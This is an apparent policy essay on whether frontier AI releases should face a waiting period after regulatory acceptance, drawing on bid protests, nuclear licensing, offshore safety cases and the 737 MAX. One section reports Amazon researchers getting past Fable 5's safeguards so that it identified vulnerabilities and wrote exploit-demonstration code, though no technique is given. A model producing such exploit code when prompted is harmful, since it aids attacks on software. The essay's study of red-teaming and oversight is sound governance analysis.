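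Much of this would apply to an AI regulator, which is also a public body with a budget and a future to protect. It would apply less well to a developer, which has no appropriation for Congress to cut. AI examiners would also have a harder question to answer than GAO, which compares an agency's decision with the criteria the agency announced. In one 2025 case, GAO found that the winning bidder had proposed staff for only nine of the required eleven months, which anyone can verify from the documents. AI examiners would have to judge whether a bypass makes a model unacceptably dangerous, and a regulator could reject their judgement without looking unreasonable.

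In a bid protest, a losing company also pays lawyers to find the mistake. Rival AI developers have similar knowledge and motives, but they would be trying to delay a competitor, and they might one day need the same evidence to defend their own models. Another advantage of bid protests is that the freeze normally lasts until GAO decides. When GAO lost its funding for 43 days in autumn 2025, it extended its deadlines by a day for each day it was closed and resolved all 249 pending cases within the extended limits. Under the imaginary statute's default release rule, a similar closure would have allowed every waiting model to be released unexamined.

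### The shutdown of Fable 5

The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 began with a finding by Amazon, an outside company with no authority over the release. Its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon shared its report with the Trump administration, and according to RANE (2026) the report raised concern in the White House about China's access to the model.

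The Commerce Department used export controls, a power that Congress designed for goods and technology leaving the country. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, and Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The ban on foreign nationals applied even to Anthropic's employees. The company cut off American customers too because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, later sued the government over the loss of access.

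In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company later tested eight other models, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, found that all could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, and concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unusual. Anthropic was defending its own product, but other laboratories can repeat this kind of comparison. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

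On June 26 the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Customers began to regain Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after they lost it. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) quotes the letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. No statute required the government's approval, but *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

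The episode shows that a finding can stop a release even if its author has no veto, provided that it reaches an official who has the power to act and is willing to use it. It is less reassuring about whether such decisions are accurate. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government shut Fable 5 down over something that much weaker models could do. If officials had received the same report during a waiting period, they could have run that comparison before anyone lost access.

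### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request from the government in the same month that Anthropic received an order. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and had thought it might have to stagger the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners.

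The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI started the limited preview on June 26 and released the model more widely about two weeks later.

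OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Its public statement said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government, whereas Altman had told staff that officials were approving them one by one. Anthropic's models were still unavailable when OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI could see what a refusal might lead to. But according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so the shutdown may not fully explain why OpenAI cooperated.

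OpenAI also had its own reasons for a gradual launch. It wrote that its tests could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. Outside experts kept attacking the safeguards during the preview, and the company wanted to learn how often those safeguards would interrupt legitimate work. The two weeks may have produced useful evidence, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account what government testers found or whether any finding changed the model before its general release.

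### Discretion or oversight

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to how the US government did it. She defines a governance process as one with published thresholds, time limits and outcomes that people can understand, and contrasts it with discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. In the summer of 2026, a developer could not have predicted whether officials would restrict its model, how long the restriction would last, or where to appeal. By August, roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

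An unpublished request can still prevent harm, which is consistent with De Mooy's argument, but outsiders can't tell whether the request was justified, mistaken or politically motivated. Anthropic was in court with the administration over the company's designation as a supply chain risk when the order arrived. That doesn't prove the order was retaliation, but published reasons would have made the suspicion easier to test. Officials who never explain their decisions also lose a chance to learn from them, because outside experts can't tell them that a bypass was trivial.

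The government had substantial reasons for acting. Quartz (2026) reports that the government wanted to test the security of new models before their wider release, and officials were worried that people could misuse a very capable model. Publishing the evidence for a bypass could teach other people to use it. Congress had provided no specific procedure for stopping a dangerous model, so officials who believed the Amazon report had to use a power poorly suited to the task or use none. A public process with notice and appeals might also have been too slow if the bypass had been as serious as they feared.

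These reasons justify keeping techniques secret and acting quickly in an emergency, but they don't explain why a review's existence, length and outcome should stay secret. De Mooy notes that export rules have long published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She would have every AI review end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons, and would let the developer release the model if time ran out. To restrict the model any longer, the government would have to name its legal authority. She would also let the developer appeal to another government body.

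A statutory waiting period could supply much of this but would not by itself remove the informal powers. Outside testers, including the US government, had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and the export order still came. A developer examined for thirty days could receive the same kind of order on day 33. To prevent that, the legislature would have to require officials to raise during the wait anything they already knew, and to base later emergency orders only on new evidence.

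## Nuclear power

In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the United States adopted something close to a waiting period after acceptance. A newly licensed reactor could not start until senior officials had reviewed the decision to license it. Within two years the regulator was trying to shorten the wait. Other relevant examples from nuclear power include a committee that advises before the decision, a European court ruling on when advice must arrive, and a board whose advice the US energy secretary must answer in public.

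### Advice before the licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Before the NRC decides on an application, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reviews the safety analysis and publishes its advice, which the NRC may reject. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the Atomic Energy Act requires the ACRS to advise on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate.

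In 1956 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued a construction permit for the Fermi fast breeder reactor near Detroit, even though its reactor safety committee had warned that it lacked the information to be confident the reactor would be safe. The agency at first kept the warning from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and making its reports on licence applications public.

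By the usual account, the builders of the same reactor later added zirconium plates to the bottom of its vessel at the committee's urging, as protection in case the fuel melted. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. An AI developer that repairs a safeguard between day 20 and day 30 of the hypothetical waiting period runs a similar risk that the change will cause a failure.

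The committee had more success that year with two larger plants, Indian Point 2 and Dresden 3. Its members worried that a melted core could break through the containment building, and their questions helped persuade the manufacturers to strengthen the emergency cooling systems. The plants were still at the permit stage, so the engineers could make the change on paper.

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the statute allows. The order also directed the committee to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC's description of the order uses the phrase "unique, novel and noteworthy", which would be a stricter test if applied literally.

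Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises nuclear regulators, told Government Executive (2025) that the committee had recently added members with expertise in new reactor designs and would now have to lose some of them. The committee has kept working under the narrower instructions. PolicyRisk (2025) lists a meeting in November 2025 on the construction permit for the Kemmerer plant.

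Reserving scarce expert time for what is new is reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as new before the experts have looked. Indian Point 2 was a larger version of a familiar type of reactor, and the danger the committee saw came from its size. An AI examiner limited to novel issues could likewise skip a model that its developer describes as a larger version of the last one.

### The wait after Three Mile Island

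When opponents contest a reactor licence, a licensing board inside the NRC hears the case. Before the accident, a decision in the applicant's favour took effect at once, even if the opponents appealed. The NRC suspended this "immediate effectiveness" rule in late 1979. From then on, an internal appeal board had 60 days to consider whether the licence should stay on hold during the appeal, and the commissioners who head the agency aimed to make their own decision within another 20 days.

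The appeal board and the commissioners could both keep a plant from starting, a veto that the examiners in the imaginary AI statute lack. The licence also did not take effect by default when the 60 days ended. If the commissioners missed their own target, they had to explain why and estimate how much longer they needed.

An 80-day hold has little effect while a plant is still under construction. But after the accident, the NRC moved most of its licensing staff to investigating the causes and writing new rules. Licence reviews fell behind while construction went on. The agency expected several plants to be finished before they were licensed to run, so the hold would delay completed plants. The staff shortage caused most of the delay, but the hold was easier to shorten than the backlog.

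In May 1981 the NRC's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, presented four options to the commissioners in *Final Rulemaking on Appendix B to Part 2*.

| Option | Wait after a favourable decision | Who looks before the plant starts | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the 1979 procedure | About 80 days | Appeal board, then commissioners | Over two-thirds of those who commented |
| Option A | 10 days for fuel loading and low-power tests, 30 days for full power | Commissioners | Few, some of them as a compromise |
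| Option B | None | Nobody; both reviews continue while the plant runs | The nuclear industry |
| Restore the old rule | None | Nobody, unless a party asks for a stay | Many in the industry, as their first choice |

About 90 people and organisations had commented. Those who wanted to keep the wait argued that an appeal board would find it harder to rule against a plant that was already running. They also cited the presidential inquiry into the accident, which had criticised the commissioners for isolating themselves from licensing. The industry replied that the NRC's staff, the ACRS and the licensing board had already examined each plant, that opponents could ask for a stay, and that the NRC could suspend a plant after it started. It also argued that delay would cost money and mean burning more oil.

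People on both sides doubted that a short review could work. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the commissioners still had basic safety questions to settle. Commonwealth Edison, a power company, wrote, "To be blunt, we do not believe the Commission is capable" of meeting the 10-day and 30-day limits. Lawyers for another power company feared that a cursory look would draw attention away from detailed analysis.

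Bickwit saw nothing in the comments that would change anyone's mind. He recommended Option A because he thought it was the only one a majority of commissioners would support. He did not estimate how long a proper review would take. The 30 days in Trump's executive order on AI resulted from a similar compromise.

To make 30 days feasible, Option A limited the commissioners' review to significant policy issues that their personal staff had brought to them, so they would not reread the whole record. AI examiners with twenty days would have to be similarly selective, but they would not have the benefit of a prior hearing that tested the evidence, as the commissioners did in contested reactor cases. Bickwit also liked a power company's suggestion that the commissioners could waive the wait in advance when a case needed no new policy guidance. An AI regulator could do the same for minor updates.

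His paper also questioned the draft rule's test for keeping a plant on hold, which was whether operation "would prejudice correct resolution of serious safety issues". Bickwit worried that a reader could limit this to cases in which running the plant would make later improvements prohibitively expensive. He preferred a broader public interest test that would weigh how serious the issue was, how likely the board was to have decided it wrongly, and how much operating the plant would interfere with resolving it correctly.

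An AI regulator could use the same factors to decide whether to suspend an acceptance. Suppose examiners raise a serious doubt with perhaps a one-in-five chance of being right. If the model will run on the developer's own servers, the regulator might let the launch proceed and fix any problem later. If the developer were about to publish the weights, the same doubt would justify a suspension.

The commissioners' review continued after the backlog ended. When the NRC later abolished its appeal boards, it still required the commissioners to authorise certain licensing decisions before they took effect. Section 2.340 of the agency's rules eventually restored the original default, under which a favourable decision takes effect immediately unless a party shows good cause for delay. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to write new regulations, so the default may change again.

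Congress was slower to help with the backlog. The agency had asked in March 1981 for power to issue temporary operating licences, and an April 1983 announcement from the NRC (1983) calls the law that granted it recent. The same law let the agency approve licence amendments before holding a public hearing if they posed no significant hazard. This separated minor changes from major ones, much as the AI bills try to do with the term "substantial modification".

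There is little evidence on whether the 80-day wait caught mistakes. The NRC proposed to shorten it before anyone could have known how well it worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in its comments that the commissioners had not yet reviewed any contested operating licence that raised issues from Three Mile Island.

### Why the advice must come first

Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty deals with radioactive waste that might contaminate a neighbouring country. Under the text in EUR-Lex's *Article 37* (2016), a member state must give the European Commission general data on any plan to dispose of such waste. This requirement covers the gases and liquids that a nuclear plant discharges in normal operation. The Commission must consult a group of experts and deliver an opinion within six months, but the state does not have to follow it.

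France built its Cattenom plant on the Moselle, 9 kilometres from Luxembourg and 12 from Germany. According to Darcet-Felgen and Canton's *Rechtsgutachten zum Atomkraftwerk Cattenom* (2017), a legal opinion for two German states, France authorised the plant's discharges on February 21, 1986, and the first of its four reactors started on October 24. One of those states, Saarland, and other opponents challenged the authorisations in a Strasbourg court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether France had to send its data before authorising the discharges or only before they began.

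The first reactor started eight months after the authorisation, so France had something like a long waiting period after acceptance. If advice is useful whenever it arrives before any harm can occur, France could have sent the data during those months. The European Commission had accepted this. In 1989 the industry minister, answering a question from the French deputy Marie-Noëlle Lienemann titled *Risque nucleaire*, said the Commission had told the Court that France's timing fully complied with the Commission's 1982 recommendation.

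The European Court of Justice disagreed with both in *Saarland and Others v Minister for Industry, Post and Telecommunications and Tourism* (1988). It reasoned that Article 37 aims to prevent the risk of contamination, and that the Commission's guidance is very important for this purpose, particularly because only the Commission has an overview of the nuclear industry throughout the Community. The state must therefore be able to examine the Commission's opinion in detail while it "can still" take the suggestions into account, even though it is free to reject them. The Court concluded that the Commission must receive the data before the state authorises the discharges.

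The conclusion makes most sense if governments are less open to advice about an authorisation they have already granted. A government may still have the legal power to amend its decision before the plant starts, but its officials have already defended the plan and the operator is relying on it. An Irish minister told the Irish parliament that the Court had adopted Ireland's argument on this point (Oireachtas, 1988). Ireland had no nuclear plants, so it was more likely to give advice through the Commission than to receive it.

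This reasoning is a serious objection to the imaginary AI statute, which brings in the examining bodies only after the regulator has accepted the safety case. The statute leaves ten days for a response, compared with eight months at Cattenom. Defenders of the statute can answer that the Court was interpreting one article of one treaty, and that a regulator with an explicit power to reopen its decision and a duty to reply before release is better placed to use late advice than France was. Most of what examiners do, such as attacking safeguards and checking the developer's argument, does not depend on the regulator's reasons, though defenders can say that examiners cannot check those reasons until the regulator has them.

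A legislature could meet the objection by having the safety case sent to the examiners on January 5, when the regulator receives it. They would have eight weeks to advise the regulator before acceptance, and the regulator would respond to their advice in its decision. A short wait after acceptance would let the examiners check that response and test any late changes to the model.

### What the opinions have changed

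Saarland won on timing, but the reactors at Cattenom remained. France issued new authorisations for the first two in October 1988 and the other two in August 1989, and in 1995 the Strasbourg court held the discharges lawful. In replying to Lienemann, the industry minister also said that the European Commission had examined the plant and found the French precautions sufficient.

France followed the ruling when it changed the plant's limits on liquid discharges in 2004. The European Commission's *Commission opinion of 22 June 2004 concerning the plan for the disposal* (2004) records that France sent its data on January 6, and the opinion followed 168 days later. Darcet-Felgen and Canton date the French authorisation to June 23, the next day. The opinion cleared the plan, so France had little to reconsider, but one day is hardly enough time to examine an opinion in detail. Requiring the opinion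 to come first doesn't ensure that a government considers it.

Opinions under Article 37 have almost always been favourable. The European Commission issued 52 opinions on plans in eight countries from July 1994 to December 2003, according to its *Report on the application of Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty* (2005). It found none of the plans likely to cause significant contamination in another member state. Its few suggestions were modest, such as finishing a programme of environmental monitoring or exchanging more information with neighbours about possible accidents.

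The 52 favourable opinions have two possible explanations. Governments may have prepared their plans carefully because they knew that foreign experts would read them, or the plans may have been safe anyway and the procedure may have added little. The totals don't show which is right, so a researcher would have to compare the first drafts of the plans with the submitted versions to see whether governments made changes in anticipation of the experts' questions. The designers of an AI waiting period could make this comparison possible by requiring developers to keep the drafts of their safety cases.

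According to the report, the Commission usually met its six-month deadline, although translating the documents took much of that time. It gave governments three weeks on average to answer requests for further information, but some took four to eight weeks or longer, often to supply information they should have sent at the start. The Commission proposed restarting the six-month period when a government answered late.

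Governments did not have to follow the Commission's opinions, but the Commission could take them to court for failing to ask for one. It opened 12 infringement proceedings over the same period to enforce this duty. Eight ended in agreement before reaching a court, and three led to cases that were still pending in 2005.

The European Commission's later guidance, *Commission Recommendation of 11 October 2010 on the application of Article 37* (2010), asks governments to send their data a year before authorisation if possible, and at least six months before. After receiving an opinion, a government should say what it will do about any recommendations and send the Commission the final authorisation, so that officials can compare it with the plan they reviewed. An AI statute could similarly require the developer to send examiners the version of the model it releases.

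Under the 2010 recommendation, a government must resubmit a plan that already has an opinion if it wants looser discharge limits or if the possible consequences of an accident have grown. Otherwise, it normally need not consult again. The same test would work for changes to an AI model's safeguards, but it is harder to apply to retraining, which can make a model safer in one respect and more dangerous in another.

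The recommendation also allows the Commission, in exceptional cases, to ask for data on a type of operation it had assumed to be harmless, even if the government has already authorised the operation. The government should then review its authorisation in light of the Commission's opinion. So even after Cattenom, the Commission considers advice given after a decision worthwhile, provided that the decision-maker reconsiders.

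According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court ruled in a later case that the treaty does not cover military installations. The Commission had complained that Britain had not told it of plans to decommission a military reactor in London. People living downwind have the same interest in a military reactor as in a civilian one. Similarly, an AI model can have the same flaw whether an intelligence agency or a bank uses it.

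### A duty to answer

Congress made the duty to reply much stricter in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and laboratories, where the department otherwise largely regulates itself. It can investigate and recommend, but it can't order a facility to close. It reviews these facilities while they are being designed and operated, and work doesn't have to pause for the review.

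After the board publishes a recommendation, the energy secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part, and must publish the answer. If the secretary rejects it, the board has 30 days to repeat or revise it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report to Congress. If the board believes a threat is imminent or severe, it also sends the recommendation to the president.

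Without extensions, a full disagreement can therefore take 105 days, while the hypothetical AI statute allows ten. A regulator could write a short reply in that time, but the examiners could not answer it before launch. A legislature that wanted them to answer would have to start the exchange earlier or let the regulator suspend its acceptance while the exchange continued.

Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations. In 2019, however, the department rejected one about the risk of high radiation doses to workers at its tritium facilities in South Carolina, mainly arguing that it was already dealing with the problem. That answer was plausible but also convenient for the department. Because the department had to publish it, the board and Congress could check whether the work was under way.

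Accepting a finding may not lead to a prompt repair. The secretary must normally produce an implementation plan within 90 days, but the work can take years while the facility stays open. An AI developer could similarly accept a finding on day 25, promise a repair in three months and launch on day 30. The developer should therefore have to state in its reply what will happen before release and what will protect users until the repair is ready.

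In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the board's access to documents and staff. Congress amended the law the following year to protect that access, and the department revised its order. Some of the board's five seats have also repeatedly been empty for long periods. Restricted access and vacancies can both limit the recommendations the board is able to write, and the secretary has to answer only those recommendations.

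### Few plants, slow construction and known physics

Nuclear advisers work very slowly by AI developers' standards. The European Commission issued 52 opinions between 1994 and 2003, or about one every nine or ten weeks. If an opinion on an AI model took six months, the developer could have replaced the model several times before the opinion arrived.

Slow construction also allows time for early advice without delaying the plant. France authorised construction of Cattenom's first reactors in June 1982, more than four years before the first one started. Advisers could have spent six of those months on the discharge plan without postponing that start. An AI model has no comparable construction period after its design is settled, and it is usually finished by the time the developer submits the safety case. The nearest equivalent is the regulator's own review, which is another reason to let examiners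 begin when that review does.

The physics of nuclear power is also much better understood than the risks of frontier AI. A government's submission under Article 37 includes wind patterns, river flows, expected discharges and the models used to estimate how much radiation reaches people. For most types of nuclear facility, the government need not calculate doses in other countries if the highest dose nearby is below 10 microsieverts a year and nothing unusual, such as food exports, could carry the radiation abroad. Two experts who disagree about a dose can usually trace the difference to a number or an assumption. AI examiners have no agreed way to calculate the probability that a bypass will lead to a catastrophe, so a first opinion is less certain and a second is more valuable.

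The European Court's point about overview might apply more directly to AI. The Commission could offer France something useful because it had seen other countries' plans. A body that tests every developer's AI models could notice that a safeguard one developer uses had already failed at a competitor, which that developer probably wouldn't know. The body would build up this knowledge only if developers had to give it access each time and it could keep experienced staff between reviews.

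A regulator keeps its authority over a nuclear plant after the plant starts operating. French operators must normally review the safety of each plant every ten years, and the national safety authority can suspend operation when a serious danger is imminent. A government could have similar powers over an AI model that runs on its developer's servers, but not over one whose weights have been published.

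## Offshore installations and aircraft

Britain's offshore oil regulator and the US aviation regulator both decide whether an installation or aircraft is safe enough before anyone may operate it. Neither imposes a general waiting period after approval. Both do most of their checking before approval and can stop operation later. The offshore rules make a small exception by requiring a wait of up to 21 days before certain risky jobs on installations the regulator has already accepted.

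### The offshore rules after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental, and killed 167 men. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) traced the explosion to a leak of condensate, a light liquid fuel, and reported that the blast knocked out the main power supply and the control room.

Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly. In a British parliamentary debate, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, said the inspectors had found faults there, including some that led to Occidental's conviction (Hansard, 1990). Frank Dobson, for the opposition, replied that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. He added that Occidental had kept the same work-permit and handover arrangements after an earlier death on the platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought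 the inspectors had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should write a safety case for its installation and that no new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government agreed and moved offshore regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

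HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) records that owners of existing installations submitted 216 safety cases by November 1993 and could keep operating without an acceptance until the end of November 1995. A new AI law would need a similar transition for models already on sale, because withdrawing them all on the day the law took effect would cut off their users.

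### Notice, acceptance and objection

The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, set a minimum notice period for each step, and the regulator can shorten any of these periods.

| Step | Minimum notice | What the operator needs before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a new production platform | Six months | Acceptance |
| Bringing in a mobile drilling rig | Three months | Acceptance |
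| Making a material change to an accepted safety case | Three months, or six weeks for joint work with another installation | Acceptance |
| Drilling a well | 21 days | No objection from the regulator |
| Joint work by two or more installations | 21 days | No objection from the regulator |
| Altering a well from a production platform without drilling | 10 days | No objection from the regulator |

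The notice period runs from the day the operator sends its safety case, so an early acceptance could create an unintended wait. If the regulator accepted a platform's case after four months, the operator would have to wait two more months unless the regulator shortened the period. In practice, assessment takes up nearly all of the period. Under HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021), a timetable for its assessors, specialists start reading a production platform's case on day 16, the operator has until day 104 to answer their concerns, and the decision comes between days 176 and 180.

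The operator of a new production platform must also send the regulator an outline of the design, early enough to act on any comments that arrive within three months. The regulator must either comment or say that it has no comments. The 1992 regulations had a similar stage, and HSE found that some operators had submitted their design cases too late for its assessment to affect the project much. HSE attributed this partly to how much detail the operators had tried to include, since "a detailed submission is almost inevitably a late one". AI developers face the same choice, because a safety case written before training ends can still influence the model but will contain few test results.

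### What acceptance means offshore

HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance for its inspectors on an earlier version of the rules, says that acceptance is a professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". To "demonstrate" something in a safety case meant to show it, not to prove it. HSE based its decision on the safety case and the operator's answers, and did not check at that stage whether the safety case matched the platform.

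Even so, assessing safety cases on paper led to changes in structures and equipment. In its 1995 evaluation, HSE reviewed the formal notes its assessors had sent to operators about a limited number of safety cases. About 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, 45% led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% only produced more information. The major changes HSE listed cost from about £10,000 to about £8 million each. HSE thought the indirect effect might be at least as large, because operators who expected a thorough reading had a reason to fix problems before submitting their safety cases, but it could not measure this.

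All of these changes came before acceptance, when the operator still needed HSE to accept its case. An assessor could mark a concern as one the operator had to resolve first. The examining bodies in the hypothetical AI statute could raise the same concern on day 20, but the developer would already have its acceptance.

### The verifier

Under the 2015 regulations, each operator must set up a scheme in which an independent, competent verifier examines the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident and those meant to prevent or limit one. For a production platform, the scheme must be in place before the operator completes the design and remain in place for the installation's life. The verifier reads specifications, watches work in progress, tests equipment and recommends repairs.

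Verifiers report to the operator and have no veto. The operator must keep a record of their reports and its responses. When it submits its safety case, it must state that the critical equipment is or will be suitable, after considering the verifiers' reports and reservations. If the equipment later fails, investigators can compare that statement with the warnings the operator had received.

This verification is close to what defenders of an AI waiting period want from an examining body, but the verifier has years to do the work, and the regulator can read the reports before deciding. The drawback is that the operator chooses and pays the verifier. The regulations require verifiers to be independent of anything they examine, and in earlier guidance HSE told inspectors to take enforcement action when a verifier lacked independence or competence. A government examining body would not depend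 on the developer for payment, but it would probably not see the model during development.

### Powers during operation

After accepting an operator's safety case, the regulator can still order the operator to revise it, giving reasons and at least 28 days to do so. If the revision is not good enough, the regulator can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating. The regulator can also forbid operation when it considers the measures against a major accident insufficient. If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce the risk, stopping the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours.

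Every safety case also gets a thorough review at least every five years. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* describes the aim as giving operators, workers and the regulator confidence that the case is still fundamentally sound. Five years would be far too long for an AI model, but a power to suspend an acceptance would let the regulator act on an examiner's late report.

### The 21-day exception

Drilling a well is one of the most dangerous activities on an installation, yet the regulations do not treat it as a material change to the safety case. An operator with an accepted case sends the regulator a description of the planned well, waits 21 days, and can then begin work unless the regulator has objected.

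This is a fixed wait after acceptance with a default release rule, so it shares two features with the imaginary AI statute. It lacks the third, because the body that examines the plan can block the plan. It also covers a much narrower subject, because the regulator has already accepted the installation and how the company manages it, and needs to consider only what is different about this well. Three weeks is more reasonable for that than for an entire platform.

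An AI regulator could divide the process the same way, with eight weeks to assess the safety case for a new model and then 21 days' notice from the developer before it adds a risky feature, such as agents that work without supervision. Two other offshore rules would also work well for AI. An operator planning a material change to a notified well must first consult an independent well examiner and must send the examiner's report to the regulator with the details of the change.

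### Hold points

A hold point is a stage at which work stops until somebody has checked the evidence from the previous stage. Engineers use hold points in construction, for example before pouring concrete over steel that nobody can inspect afterwards, and in commissioning, when they bring a finished plant into use.

In May 2024 the French nuclear regulator authorised the power company EDF to load fuel into Flamanville 3, a reactor in Normandy. EDF still needed the regulator's agreement before starting the chain reaction, before going above 25% of full power and before going above 80%. The regulator agreed to the first step on September 2, and EDF started the chain reaction the next day. The reactor shut down automatically a day later. It was producing almost no power at the time, so EDF could investigate with little danger to anyone. The company connected the plant to the grid that December.

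A hold point differs from a waiting period in two ways that matter for AI. It has no fixed length and lasts longer if results are poor. It also follows a stage in which the plant did something new, so the people checking have evidence that did not exist when the regulator gave its previous permission. Leaving a completed reactor idle for thirty days would not have produced any of that evidence.

### How the 737 MAX passed certification

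An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's finding that a design meets the safety standards. Each aircraft built to the design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues both, but it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the checking on its behalf. The law required no waiting period between the FAA's certification of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 in March 2017 and the aircraft's first passenger service with an airline that May.

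The new model had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so.

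The FAA had the power to ground the MAX after the first crash. Scrutiny during operation failed in the following months because the FAA judged the remaining risk temporarily acceptable, and a waiting period before release would not have changed that judgement.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the original certification. It reported in October 2019 that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without fully updating the certification documents, and that the FAA had never assessed the system as a whole. Examiners with twenty days and the official file would therefore have read an out-of-date description. They could still have found the flaw by asking what happened when the single sensor failed, but they would have had less reason to ask.

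### The reviews before the return to service

The FAA also set up a Technical Advisory Board to review Boeing's redesign of MCAS, with members from the Air Force, NASA, a Transportation Department research centre and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification. The board could not block the aircraft's return, but the FAA committed to receiving its final report before deciding whether the redesign complied with the rules. The advice therefore arrived in time to influence the decision, as the advisory committee's advice does in American reactor licensing.

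The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and switches off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and the pilots can always overpower it. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the redesign in a simulator found that a fault in a flight-control computer could push the nose down in a way that was hard to correct quickly, so Boeing rewrote the software to make the two computers check each other. The FAA also made Boeing separate some wiring and required pilots to train in a simulator. It published its proposed requirements in August 2020, took public comments for 45 days and lifted the grounding on November 18, twenty months after imposing it.

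Foreign authorities had more leverage than the board because each could keep the MAX out of its own airspace. The European regulator insisted on its own review and asked for a third source of sensor data, which Boeing agreed to develop later. Europe and Canada also let pilots silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews in both crashes. The FAA had not required this. Both cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and China followed that December. In December 2022, the US Congress required Boeing to add the extra sensor data and a way to silence the warning across the MAX fleet. This wrote into law advice that the FAA had not adopted two years earlier but that foreign regulators had since taken up.

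Congress had already changed certification itself in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can alter a flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf, and it may not delegate certain critical findings until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, such as how quickly a pilot will react. For each new large airliner, it must also convene a team of specialists from different fields to advise on the application. Congress put this additional scrutiny before the certification decision and added no waiting period after it, even though two crashes had just shown that the FAA could accept a dangerous design.

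### Whether a model's release can have stages

Both industries had good reasons to concentrate scrutiny before acceptance and during operation. Before acceptance, as in nuclear licensing, engineers can still change the design and the regulator has no decision to defend. During operation, wear and unusual conditions reveal faults that do not appear in any document. A pause between the two would leave a very expensive machine idle and teach examiners little they could not have learned earlier. The second of these objections to a pause is weaker for AI, because examiners can run a finished model as much as they like during a wait.

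Physical production also limits how fast a fault can spread. Nearly two years after airlines started using the 737 MAX, Boeing had delivered fewer than 400 of them. A developer can give a new model to millions of people in an afternoon, but if the model runs on its own servers, it can instead offer the model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. A regulator could place a hold point before each increase. On a service with a hundred million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would appear about once a day at the 1% stage, so examiners would see about seven cases in a week if the developer's monitoring detected them.

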